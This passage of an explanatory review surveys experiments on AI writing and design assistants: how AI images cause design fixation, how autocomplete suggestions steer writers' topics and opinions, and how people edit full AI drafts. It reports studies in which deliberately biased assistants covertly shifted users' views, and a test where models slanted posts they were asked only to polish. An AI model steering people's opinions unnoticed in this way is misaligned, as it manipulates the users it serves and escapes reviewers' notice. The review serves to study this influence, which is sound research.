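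But these comparisons had only 31 or 32 people each, and the reduced versions removed more than initiative. The version without exchanges started by the person also lacked the command for writing one's own sentence, which people might miss for its own sake. Even the AI's own suggestions appeared only after the user chose them from a menu, so it never really interrupted anyone. The study therefore provides little evidence about software that puts a draft on the screen before anyone asks.

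### An agent that learns how to divide the work

In *Beyond Following*, a 2024 study, Lin and colleagues built an agent that acts without being asked. A person and the agent took turns improving a short story in four parts, and the agent stepped in once the person had made substantial edits. It could rewrite the first half, rewrite the second half or write a brief review, and it had to learn which of these the person wanted.

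The method, called Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. For each action, the agent keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1.
2. At each turn, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each action and takes the action with the highest. The draws come from a beta distribution, whose average is α / (α + β), so actions that have earned good ratings tend to win.
3. The person rates both the choice of action and the resulting text as good (1) or bad (0). The reward r is 0.8 × the rating of the action + 0.2 × the rating of the text.
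4. The agent adds r to that action's α and 1 − r to its β.

Suppose the agent rewrites the ending, and its partner is glad to have help there but dislikes the new text. The reward is 0.8, so α becomes 1.8, β becomes 1.2, and the average draw for this action rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the agent writes good text for an opening that the person wanted to keep, the reward is 0.2 and the average draw for that action falls to 0.4. The agent can then leave the opening to the person, even though its text was good.

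Lin and colleagues compared this agent with one that chose among the same actions at random. The 39 participants used both agents, for ten turns each. They were more likely to say that the learning agent had learned to collaborate with them (69%, against 51% for the random one). More would also recommend it (44% against 21%, with the rest undecided). They were about equally likely to say that each agent had produced a good story (72% and 69%).

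The experiment doesn't show what share of the work people like to keep, because the researchers told everyone to write the first half and leave the rest to the AI as far as possible. The learning agent also prompted people for ratings after every turn, while the random one offered only a way to reverse its changes. These prompts may have made people feel that the agent was learning. The learning failed outright for at least one participant, who complained of doing all the work because the learning agent almost refused to touch the second half, and who preferred the random agent.

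### Design fixation

Design fixation is a designer's tendency to stick to ideas she has already seen or had, so she explores fewer alternatives. It resembles anchoring, but it affects the features and concepts of a design instead of numerical estimates.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues tested whether AI images help people escape design fixation. They gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. All had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in the industry. Everyone first saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. The researchers then randomly assigned 20 people to work without help, 20 to search Google Images for inspiration, and 20 to generate pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator.

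They used four measures:

- **Fixation** is the share of the example's 14 features that reappear in a sketch. A sketch with five of them scores 5/14, or 0.36.
- **Fluency** is the number of sketches a person made.
- **Variety** is how many kinds of idea a person tried. Two raters who did not know the purpose of the sorting or who had used which tool grouped all 277 sketches into 83 clusters. A person's score is the number of clusters her sketches fall into, minus 1, divided by 82.
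- **Originality** is the share of other participants who did not draw anything in the same cluster. If 6 of the other 59 did, the sketch scores 1 − 6/59, or 0.90.

The estimates from their statistical model work out roughly as follows:

| | No help | Image search | AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features repeated in a typical sketch | 24% | 33% | 35% |
| Number of sketches, compared with no help | – | 39% fewer | 19% fewer |
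| Variety, compared with no help | – | 32% lower | 25% lower |
| Originality | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

People who used AI images clearly copied more from the example than people who worked without help, and so did people who searched for images, by a similar amount. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues' estimates show more ideas, and more varied ones, with AI than with image search, although the researchers conclude the opposite. The AI group had fewer and less varied ideas than people who worked without help, but these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers call the effects on originality negligible.

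Output fell partly because everyone had only 20 minutes, and the AI group spent some of that time writing prompts and waiting for Midjourney instead of sketching. Once the statistical model adjusted for this, the AI group was no less productive than the group without help. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that looking at pictures made people copy more from the example, but little evidence that AI pictures were worse than ordinary ones.

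The participants led in the sense that they wrote every prompt. But 57% of the 117 prompts contained the word "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox", and 44% contained a word from the written brief. Midjourney produced what they asked for, and 44% of its images were humanoid robots much like the example. Sketches also tended to share more features with the example when the AI images just before them shared more features with it (a correlation of 0.56).

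That correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the copying. A person already thinking about robots would ask for robots and draw robots, even if the images made no difference. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to choose the images at random instead of letting participants' prompts determine them.

The fixation score also doesn't measure copying from the AI's images. One participant typed "goddess", got pictures of women, and drew three similar women's faces. These sketches scored low on fixation because they had little in common with the example robot, but they closely followed the AI's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", in which a person avoids copying one example but copies another. AI images don't always have this effect. Another participant worked through eight sets of images, drew a robot based on Einstein, abandoned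 it and ended with an abstract design that looked nothing like the example.

### Later experiments on design

Several later experiments found benefits, but they used different tasks, tools and measures, so they are not direct replications. In *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Bin and colleagues, 2024), 36 designers made social media adverts with and without an image generator. Five experts from the client organisation, who did not know which adverts involved AI, rated the AI-assisted ones as more creative and "weirder", but not as more useful, more attractive or better suited to the brand.

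*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports a larger experiment in which 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to use AI while coming up with ideas, while producing the final poster, at both stages or at neither. Three design professionals then rated the work. AI raised the novelty of the early ideas by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale in one group and 0.8 in another, although both had the same help at that stage. Both gains are large relative to the average score of 1.7.

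At the second stage, AI helped students from other subjects but not design students. Design students who used it took 57% longer than those who didn't, and their work was no more creative. Videos showed them revising and redoing more, which the researchers attributed to a clash between the AI's approach and the students' own. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer AI tool also found more creative ideas but slower production. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers’ cognitive load* (2026) likewise found AI most effective at the early, exploratory stage.

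*Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool meant to reduce fixation, calls the evidence on generative AI and fixation contradictory. Differences in measurement may partly explain the contradiction. The poster researchers attribute their result to reduced fixation, but their raters scored novelty, not copying. A student who would have drawn a plain landscape might ask an AI for a poster, get a striking picture of a tiger in a tea field, and copy it closely. Her work would score higher for novelty, but most of the idea would have come from the AI.

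The results for trained designers suggest that expertise makes people less willing to accept what the machine produces, though the work then takes longer. This is somewhat reassuring about professionals who review AI drafts. But these designers were following their own taste and had an established way of working, while a busy reviewer has good reasons not to spend 57% longer.

### Feeling in control and being in control

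A program can seem like a more capable partner just because it talks to people. Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement*, had 38 people sketch a shopping cart for the elderly and a chair for gamers with a program that showed them pictures for inspiration. In one version people only pressed buttons, and in the other a cartoon pencil also talked to them. Neither version used AI. The program picked some pictures at random from a prepared collection, and a researcher secretly chose others to resemble the participant's drawing. People still judged the talking version more reliable and more intelligent.

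People in both story studies seem to have misjudged the AI. Half of the participants in the 2024 study believed that an agent acting at random had learned to work with them. In the 2023 study, 62% said that the full version gave better responses to the same requests, although every version used the same underlying AI. Lin and colleagues suspect that people had better stories to work on in the full version and mistook this for better responses from the AI.

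Questionnaires are the right way to find out whether people enjoy a tool, feel that the work is theirs or can find the controls. They are much weaker evidence of who determined the result, because to judge that, people would have to know what they would have made alone.

Comparing products comes closer to showing who leads, but many such comparisons measure quality. In *collabdraw*, sketches people made with a neural network carried as much recognisable meaning as sketches people made alone, but an equally recognisable drawing can still show something the person would never have chosen to draw.

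Detailed records of the work only partly show who led, as with text. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025) describes a system that draws with a person on a shared canvas and measures how the two interact. Such a system can show that someone built on the machine's lines, but not whether she had another idea before she saw them, and she may not know herself. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* observes that there is often no clear moment when designers notice that they have decided to go along with what the AI generated first.

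Researchers could test designers' claims about control by running an anchoring experiment with AI images and then asking the designers how much they had led. If the work of those who felt most in control had shifted as far towards the images as everyone else's, their answers would not indicate who led.

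## How suggestions made during writing steer what people say

Because writing tools can log even the suggestions that writers turn down, researchers can compare what the machine offered with what people wrote.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing short posts about whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, a model based on GPT-3 offered a continuation at the cursor. The researchers had instructed the model to favour one side, and the writers did not know this.

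Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people right after they finished writing. They replayed each person's session, paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The writer had a biased assistant in 829 of these sessions and no assistant in the other 462.

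### Three steps

Bhat and colleagues call the first step attention capture. People normally start writing by searching their memory for something to say. In this study, the AI suggested a finished sentence while writers were still searching, and they read it. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one writer said. Judging a sentence also takes less effort than composing one, so writers began considering whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought.

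The second step is agreement-governed inclusion, which means that writers kept what they could agree with, and they agreed easily. Some accepted a sentence because it didn't contradict anything they planned to say, and others because they admired the prose. One took the polished wording as a sign that the assistant knew the subject. After a few good suggestions, two writers began accepting new ones without reading them to the end.

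In the third step, post-hoc personalisation, writers shortened the accepted text, swapped in words they used more often and added examples from their lives, but usually kept the idea. One writer changed the claim in a sentence that the assistant had started, "overall, social media is good for society". He removed "overall" because he wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms.

Suppose the doctor writes her reply to the man with the cough from a blank page, in an editor with this kind of autocomplete. She types "A dry cough" and pauses, and the editor adds "is a common side effect of these tablets and is usually harmless". This is true, so she keeps it and adds some advice about sleeping propped up. She agrees with every sentence in the letter and wrote much of it herself, but she had been about to ask about swelling of the lips and may now forget to.

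A suggestion can influence writers even when they reject it. One writer who disliked social media was given an assistant that suggested praise for it, and he started arguing against the suggestions. He kept his opinion, but the suggestions shaped what he argued about. Three of the 19 participants found the suggestions a constant intrusion. One of them, a trained writer, typed fast to keep them from appearing.

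### A quarter of the words

The median writer with an assistant took 28 of the 112 words in their post, or 25%, from it. To see how much the assistant influenced what people wrote about, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and global networks. They compared each topic's share of the suggestions with its share of the posts, separately for the assistant that praised social media and the one that criticised it. They did this for the full posts and again for only the words people typed themselves.

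| | Whole text | Writers' own words |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic shares that the suggestions explain | 85% | 51% |
| Rise in a topic's share of text for each extra percentage point of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Odds of writing on a topic after seeing any suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

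Odds are easy to misread. If a writer has a 20% chance of mentioning bullying in her own words, her odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.65 gives about 0.41, which is a 29% chance.

Accepting a few suggested words can change much of what a text is about, because one sentence can introduce a topic that the writer then expands on. For example, someone writing a post of five equally long sentences might accept an AI's sentence about addiction, then add two of her own about a nephew who can't put his phone down. The AI would have written 20% of the words, but 60% of the post would be about a topic it introduced.

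The 85% figure doesn't show that the assistant chose nearly everything. It describes 40 averages (20 topics for each of the two assistants), which hide most of the differences between individual writers. People and language models are also likely to bring up some of the same topics, such as friends and family when discussing social media, so the two shares would match to some degree even if nobody read the suggestions.

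Writers also influenced the suggestions, because the model continued whatever they had already written. Someone who had begun a sentence about addiction was more likely to get a suggestion about addiction, which also affects the odds in the table. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. Nobody assigned the topics at random, so the slope of 0.64 can't be read as an anchoring index, though it may look like one.

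But Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so comparing the groups gives stronger evidence. People with the positive assistant devoted more of their text to global networks than people writing alone did, and people with the critical one devoted more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both assisted groups also covered a narrower range of topics. Bhat and colleagues dropped about one session in seven because of damaged logs or unusual timings, which weakens the comparison a little. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) describes a similar effect outside political argument, in a study where suggestions tuned to particular topics changed what people wrote about when introducing themselves in online profiles.

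The assistant supplied 31% of the average post but cut average writing time by only about 7.5%, from 269 seconds to about 249. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues estimated that the pauses of people writing without the assistant would have left suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds, and they attribute most of the difference to reading and judging the suggestions.

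### Why writers felt in control

The interviewees were confident that the posts were theirs. They could reject any suggestion, edit it or delete it later, and that is what they meant by control. One admitted he had moved away from his original neutral position but was comfortable with it because he could have taken anything back. Another denied any influence because he hadn't used some of the suggestions. Writers in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reasoned similarly, and one cited the sentences he had deleted as proof that he was in charge.

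The writers were right that they could reject any suggestion, but they had no say in which ideas appeared on the screen. One person who meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong", and he would probably have accepted praise for the same reason.

Writers who accept only suggestions they agree with can still be steered on a question like whether social media is good for society, because most people can agree with points on both sides. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people without an assistant criticised social media in 38% of their sentences, praised it in 28% and did both in another 28%. An assistant that offers only criticisms can make such a writer's post more negative without suggesting anything she thinks is false.

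She is unlikely to notice, because the suggestion arrived before she had thought of her own points. A few people did notice during the replay. One said she would probably have given a different reason why social media is harmful.

### What people believe afterwards

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether a biased assistant changes people's opinions as well as their texts. They randomly assigned 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about social media with an assistant that favored it, one that criticized it, or none. The writers then answered a survey that included a question on whether social media is good for society. A separate group of 500 people judged which side each sentence took.

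The effect on the posts was d = 0.5 in each direction, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At 0.5, the average person with a positive assistant wrote a more favourable post than about 69% of people writing alone. Haste explains part of the effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But d was still 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences.

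The assistants changed people's stated opinions less than their writing, with effects on opinion of 0.22 for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. In the survey minutes later, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Few people noticed the bias. When the assistant's suggestions opposed a writer's view, 30% of writers said the suggestions were not balanced, compared with only 10% when the suggestions matched their view. This is a problem for any system that relies on reviewers to spot a slanted tool, because people who agree with the slant are less likely to notice it.

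Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in two experiments, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received pro-testing suggestions from GPT-3.5, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

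Dolan reports that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group may have differed from the rest to begin with. If they were like the writers in the 2023 experiment, however, they were probably less sympathetic to the AI's position than average, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of people who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the attitudes of people who wrote alone did not. The researchers measured attitudes only in the short term, so nobody has shown how long the shift lasts.

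### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some people in the second experiment about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but this did not reduce the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped".

The three steps suggest a reason, although the experiment wasn't designed to find one. A warning tells a writer to be suspicious of what she reads. She can follow that advice by examining a suggestion, find that she agrees with it, and still write her post about the AI's topic.

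A different kind of notice did change behaviour. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 Indian and American people write short texts about subjects such as their favourite food. Before writing, some saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. People who saw the chart took, on average, 20% less of their text from the AI.

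The chart seems to have encouraged people to write more for themselves, but it may not have helped them recognise a slanted suggestion, which an overseer may need to do. Gao and colleagues measured the share of text people wrote themselves, not their attitudes, and most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart.

Welzel and Vincent gave people live feedback, as they wrote, on how similar their text was to the AI's suggestion. People used this feedback to decide when to paraphrase. But the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed were already paraphrasing the assistant's ideas.

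### When nobody tells the model to take sides

A biased assistant is a reasonable way to study influence because the researchers know which opinion it should favor, but it exaggerates what ordinary tools do. When Jakesch and colleagues first tested theirs, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they inserted a hidden reminder of the assigned opinion just before the writer's latest sentence. A normal autocomplete has no such reminder, so it should push less against a writer who already has a firm view.

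In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then write an email asking their boss for two weeks off. About half wrote without suggestions, and the others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which had not been told to favour anything. The AI supplied 53% of the text for Indians who used it and 42% for Americans who did.

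The model's suggestions favoured Western culture without any instruction to do so. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indian writers ignored these suggestions. Three of the 36 who received suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, and the share who chose Christmas was almost the same in both groups (14% with suggestions, 13% without).

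The AI's suggestions changed how people described their topics more than which topics they chose. An Indian writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one using the AI wrote of family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Someone writing about biryani without AI gave a regional recipe with nutmeg, while someone with suggestions praised its "rich flavors".

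Agarwal and colleagues also scored how similar Indian and American essays were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average rose from 0.48 when both groups wrote alone to 0.54 when both used the AI (d = 0.44). To find out which group's writing had changed more, they compared the essays each group wrote with the AI to those the other group wrote alone. Indians' essays moved towards Americans' by d = 0.22, while Americans' moved towards Indians' by only 0.12.

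These effects are small, and the gap between them is smaller. The researchers also compared each essay with dozens of others and treated every pair as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 118 writers justifies. But another of their tests points the same way. A program guessed each writer's country from the leave email correctly 83% of the time when people wrote alone and 60% when they used the AI. Nobody needs to mention a festival in such an email, so the AI must have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

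This assistant did save time, 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Most rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second because the writer kept typing. So an assistant that offers a few words at a time may draw much less attention than one that offers whole sentences.

The two experiments also differ in what the writers knew when they started. People already have a favourite food, so an unwanted suggestion of sushi is easy to ignore. Few people have a ready list of the effects of social media, and in that experiment the suggestions changed the topics they wrote about. An assistant probably has the most influence over what the writer has not yet decided, which for the Indian writers was how to describe the festival they had chosen.

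Steering isn't always harmful. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students in Bangladesh to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, whose name and pronouns were either male or female. The students wrote alone, with a chatbot told to follow gender stereotypes, or with one told to consider only experience and skills. The researchers then measured how much more often plans for men described ambition and achievement than plans for women did. The gap was d = 0.66 when students wrote alone, 1.51 with the stereotyping chatbot, and 0.22 with the neutral one, which was too small to distinguish from chance. These figures are rough because each version of the task had only about 20 writers. The students who used a chatbot also asked it for help instead of receiving suggestions as they typed.

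All of these people wrote with models that are now well behind the best. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including the more recent gpt-5.6-luna, by asking them to improve posts on contested subjects while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Across most models and subjects, the posts still shifted in a consistent direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. When the researchers asked the models for their opinions on atheism, the answers were favourable, so a model's answers about a subject do not reliably predict how it will edit posts on it.

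No people took part in that test, so it shows that newer models can still slant a text, but it doesn't show how writers respond. A newer model might steer people more, since the writers in the interviews accepted suggestions partly because the suggestions were well written. It might also steer them less if it better predicts what they were about to say.

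## What people change when they start from a complete draft

Unlike autocomplete, which adds to a text that someone has already begun, a complete draft already has its topics, claims and wording, so the person only has to decide what to change. The two trials by Jo and Raghavan show how much people change such drafts. The researchers preregistered both trials, meaning they published their main hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

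### Two trials with stories and product pitches

In the first trial, 200 people wrote a short story. They had five minutes to outline it without AI and then 20 minutes to write. In the second, 400 people had nine minutes to write a pitch for a digital camera. A randomly chosen half of each group had GPT-5 mini in a chat window as they wrote. They had to use it at least once but could ignore what it wrote. Nobody told them to start from a draft, yet 91% of the story writers with AI and 83% of the pitch writers with AI asked for at least one complete draft.

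The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of two incentives. They promised one group bonuses for the most original texts, in a contest with few winners, and the other group a bonus for any text that met a set standard of technical quality. Everyone received the same bonus in the end, but nobody knew that while writing.

The main outcome was how similar the texts within each group were, on seven measures of meaning and style and five of wording. If the AI determines much of what people write, their texts should become more alike.

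People clearly edited the AI's first drafts, which were on average 43% more alike than the final texts on measures of meaning and style, and 36% more alike on measures of wording. This comparison was exploratory and not preregistered. Many of the story drafts began with "I woke up in" or introduced the narrator by name and character.

In the preregistered comparison, final texts written with AI were significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone in 19 of 28 tests of meaning and style. In the story trial, editing made the wording about as varied as in unaided stories, but structure and style stayed more alike. In the pitch trial, some of the wording also stayed more alike, probably because a short text with a fixed list of product features leaves little room for variation.

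Jo and Raghavan also calculated how much of the drafts' extra similarity survived:

share kept = (similarity of final texts − similarity of unaided texts) / (similarity of first AI drafts − similarity of unaided texts)

A share of 0 means that the final texts were as varied as unaided ones, and a share of 1 means that editing made no difference. On one widely used measure of meaning, the results were as follows:

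| | Extra similarity of first AI drafts | Extra similarity of final texts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, originality bonus | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Stories, quality bonus | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Pitches, originality bonus | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |
| Pitches, quality bonus | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |

Each share has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the two story groups may not really differ, but the pitch groups almost certainly do.

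Similarity isn't a fault in itself, since two doctors who answer the same question correctly should give much the same advice. Texts written with AI also got higher marks for technical quality from a language model that graded them, so a writer who wanted the quality bonus had good reason to keep most of the draft.

### What the originality bonus changed

Among people working with AI, the originality bonus made pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven measures of meaning and style. In the smaller story trial, most of the differences were in the same direction but could be due to chance. The gain in variety came with slightly lower technical quality.

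All the analyses of how people achieved this were exploratory. In the pitch trial, the median adoption score (the share of word sequences that came from the AI) was 0.67 with the originality bonus and 0.87 with the quality bonus. People offered the originality bonus kept using the AI but copied less of what it wrote. In the story trial, they also spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. In the pitch trial, they put hardly any more effort into prompts, yet their pitches were much more varied. Jo and Raghavan infer that most of the variety came from people's own edits.

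How much of a draft people keep therefore depends partly on what they expect to be rewarded for. But the two bonuses also had different rules as well as different goals, since one was awarded through a contest and the other went to anyone who met a standard. No writer was offered a reward for finding mistakes, so the trials can't show whether one would make reviewers catch more.

### Heavy and light adopters

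Most people in both trials copied either a great deal or very little from the AI, so an average adoption score describes few of them well. In the story trial, people who copied little still sent the AI just under three requests on average and spent about three minutes writing them. They often asked for a full draft, read it and then wrote their own story. Their stories were generally as varied as those of people without AI, while the stories of people who copied a great deal were more alike.

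In the pitch trial, even the half of the quality group's adopters who copied less wrote pitches that were more alike than unaided ones. The median score was 0.87, so someone in that half could still have copied most of their pitch.

People chose how much to copy, so these comparisons can't prove that copying made the texts alike. Someone who begins with an unusual idea may find the AI's draft useless and would have written an unusual story anyway.

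Heavy adopters had more experience of writing with AI than light adopters, averaging 1.84 against 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the story trial, and 2.14 against 1.68 in the pitch trial. The two groups' general experience with AI hardly differed in the pitch trial (2.63 against 2.57), so experience of writing with AI seems to matter more. Experience may lead people to trust the drafts, or people who like AI drafts may use them more often. Either way, staff who know the tool well won't necessarily change more of what it produces.

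Another experiment found no such link. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of published papers, with a possible bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some received the original abstracts and others received versions by GPT-4o. Neither familiarity with AI nor trust in it predicted how much people edited the AI's abstracts. The results may differ because Jo and Raghavan's writers chose whether to ask for a draft, while these editors were all given one.

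When Hazra and colleagues didn't reveal who had written the abstracts, people changed an average of 245 characters in the AI versions and 310 in the human ones. People found the AI versions more readable, and the more readable they found an abstract, the less they changed it. The human abstracts had already appeared at leading conferences, so poor quality probably doesn't explain the extra edits. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI versions more than the human ones. This suggests that fluent prose discourages editing unless the editor has enough expertise to look past it, although the study didn't test whether anyone caught errors.

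Telling people that an abstract came from an AI did not make them edit it more. They changed 211 characters on average, slightly fewer than when they didn't know, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

People know their own writing style well. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write texts for which they considered personal style important, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. For each task, participants listed a few details, then either wrote the text alone or edited an AI draft of about 150 words, based on those details, to reflect their style. The researchers then compared the texts using a model that represents an author's style as a list of numbers.

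Editing moved the drafts towards the editor's own style (g = 0.55, where g is read in the same way as d) and away from the AI's (g = 0.41). The drafts moved more towards the editor's style than towards other participants' styles, so people were doing more than making the text sound generally human. But the edited drafts were still much closer to the AI's style than to the editor's unaided writing (g = 1.43). They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to the editor's unaided writing.

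The edited texts may be closer to people's own style than these figures suggest. Baumler and colleagues compared each edited text with samples that the same person had written for different tasks, and most people's style differs between tasks such as writing an apology and writing wedding vows.

Many of the edits were small. People changed "assistance" to "help" and "cozy" to "comfortable", switched to British spelling, or removed punctuation they associated with AI. One person replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". Others added religious language to condolence letters.

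Participants also said they had corrected facts in about 31% of the drafts. One changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". These corrections took little effort because the writers had made up the details themselves and could spot mistakes from memory, whereas a doctor checking a draft against a long chart has to look the details up.

### Better drafts and the errors that survive them

Audio describers write the narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening in a video, so they have to check their text against the video. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners described five videos of about two minutes each. Every participant described one video from scratch, two from a poor AI draft and two from a better one. For the poor drafts, the researchers simply told an AI to describe the scene. For the better drafts, they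 also gave it professional guidelines, the soundtrack and its descriptions of earlier scenes.

On the easier videos, people took an average of 38 minutes from scratch, 30 with a poor draft and 14 with a better one. They also found the work less demanding with a better draft. Across all the videos, the AI contributed 93% of the finished description when people began with a better draft and 67% when they began with a poor one, according to a score that covers wording, timing and playback.

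The better drafts contained some errors that most people left in, so high retention was not entirely a good sign. In one origami video, a better draft described a 90-degree turn of the paper as 45 degrees, and only one of 13 people corrected it. In a neuroscience video, the draft described a circle as being around the centre of the neuron instead of the centre of one part of it, and only two of 15 people revised that description. But people did notice that another origami instruction described a horizontal fold as diagonal.

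Nobody described the origami or neuroscience videos from scratch, so it is unclear how many people would have made the same mistakes without a draft. Some people did describe a cooking video from scratch. Both the poor and the better draft for that video left out a clearly visible on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. The instruction was included by 14 of the 16 people who worked from scratch, five of the eight who had the better draft, and only one of the six who had the poor draft.

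With groups this small, the gap between working from scratch and using the better draft could easily be chance, but the drop to one in six probably isn't. Do and colleagues suggest that people with poor drafts missed an obvious omission because they were busy with other corrections. Those with poor drafts deleted an average of 11.3 descriptions per session, compared with 1.1 for people with better drafts. So a bad draft can lead people to leave out something they would have included on their own, even when they make many changes.

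A draft can also influence the words people use for their own additions. One participant noticed that the draft for a clip from the film *Tangled* didn't mention that a character was hiding, so she added that. But she called the character "the woman", as the draft did, instead of Rapunzel.

Professional translators have worked with machine drafts for much longer, a practice they call post-editing. Research reviewed by Do and colleagues found that fixing a poor machine translation can take more effort than translating from scratch, and that editors may make light changes to a flawed sentence when they ought to rebuild it.

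*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares errors in specialised translations before and after editing. Complex noun phrases and awkward style were among the ten most frequent kinds of error in the raw output of three translation systems, and they remained in the top ten whether translators or experts in language technology edited the texts. Complex noun phrases were the most frequent error in the translators' versions. These are only rankings, so the editors may have removed many errors of both kinds, but their professional training evidently didn't eliminate these typical machine errors.

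### Whose text people think it is

Signing a letter implies taking responsibility for it, which may be easier if the signer feels that the letter is hers. Psychologists call this feeling psychological ownership, and it doesn't depend on legal ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) warns that if people consistently feel less attached to AI-assisted text and less responsible for it, tools may sacrifice authorship for efficiency.

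People tend to feel less ownership of a text when the AI writes it. In the two studies in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), with 30 and 96 participants, people didn't see themselves as owners or authors of AI-generated texts, but they didn't publicly name the AI as the author either. They felt more ownership when they had more influence on the text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews similar findings. People felt less ownership when the AI acted as writer than when it acted as editor, and more when they worked its suggestions into the text by hand or wrote longer prompts.

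Who writes first may matter as well. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had used an AI tool to answer posts from online mental health communities. The tool could write a first reply or suggest improvements to a reply the person had written. When the AI wrote first, several people felt more like proofreaders than authors. When they wrote first, they described the work as collaborative, and one put the split at about 50-50. Kim and colleagues suggest that who goes first matters more than how much each side contributes. That is plausible, but it rests on a handful of interviews.

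Editing may also affect people's confidence and the quality of the result. McGuire and colleagues (2024) compared people who wrote a poem with an AI and people who edited a poem the AI had written. According to *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students*, the co-writers were more confident in their own creative ability (averaging 4.62, against 3.74 for the editors). Experts also rated their poems as more creative (14.70 against 12.53). Co-writers probably contributed both earlier and more than editors did, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

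But people who edit a draft can feel that it is theirs even when much of the AI's work remains. Baumler and colleagues' participants thought their edited texts represented their personal style as well as the texts they had written alone, although the style measure showed a large gap between the two. This comparison was exploratory, and the participants may care about different aspects of style than the model detects. After the study, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a draft in future when personal style mattered, and 20 preferred to write alone.

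The heavy adopters in Jo and Raghavan's study also spoke of giving the text their own voice, though many had made only small changes. Most participants had been dissatisfied with the AI's first draft, and rejecting or improving parts of it may have made them feel like authors. A doctor who replaces a stiff greeting with a friendlier one may feel that she has made the letter her own, but that feeling is weak evidence that she also considered the advice in it.

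### Which edits show judgement

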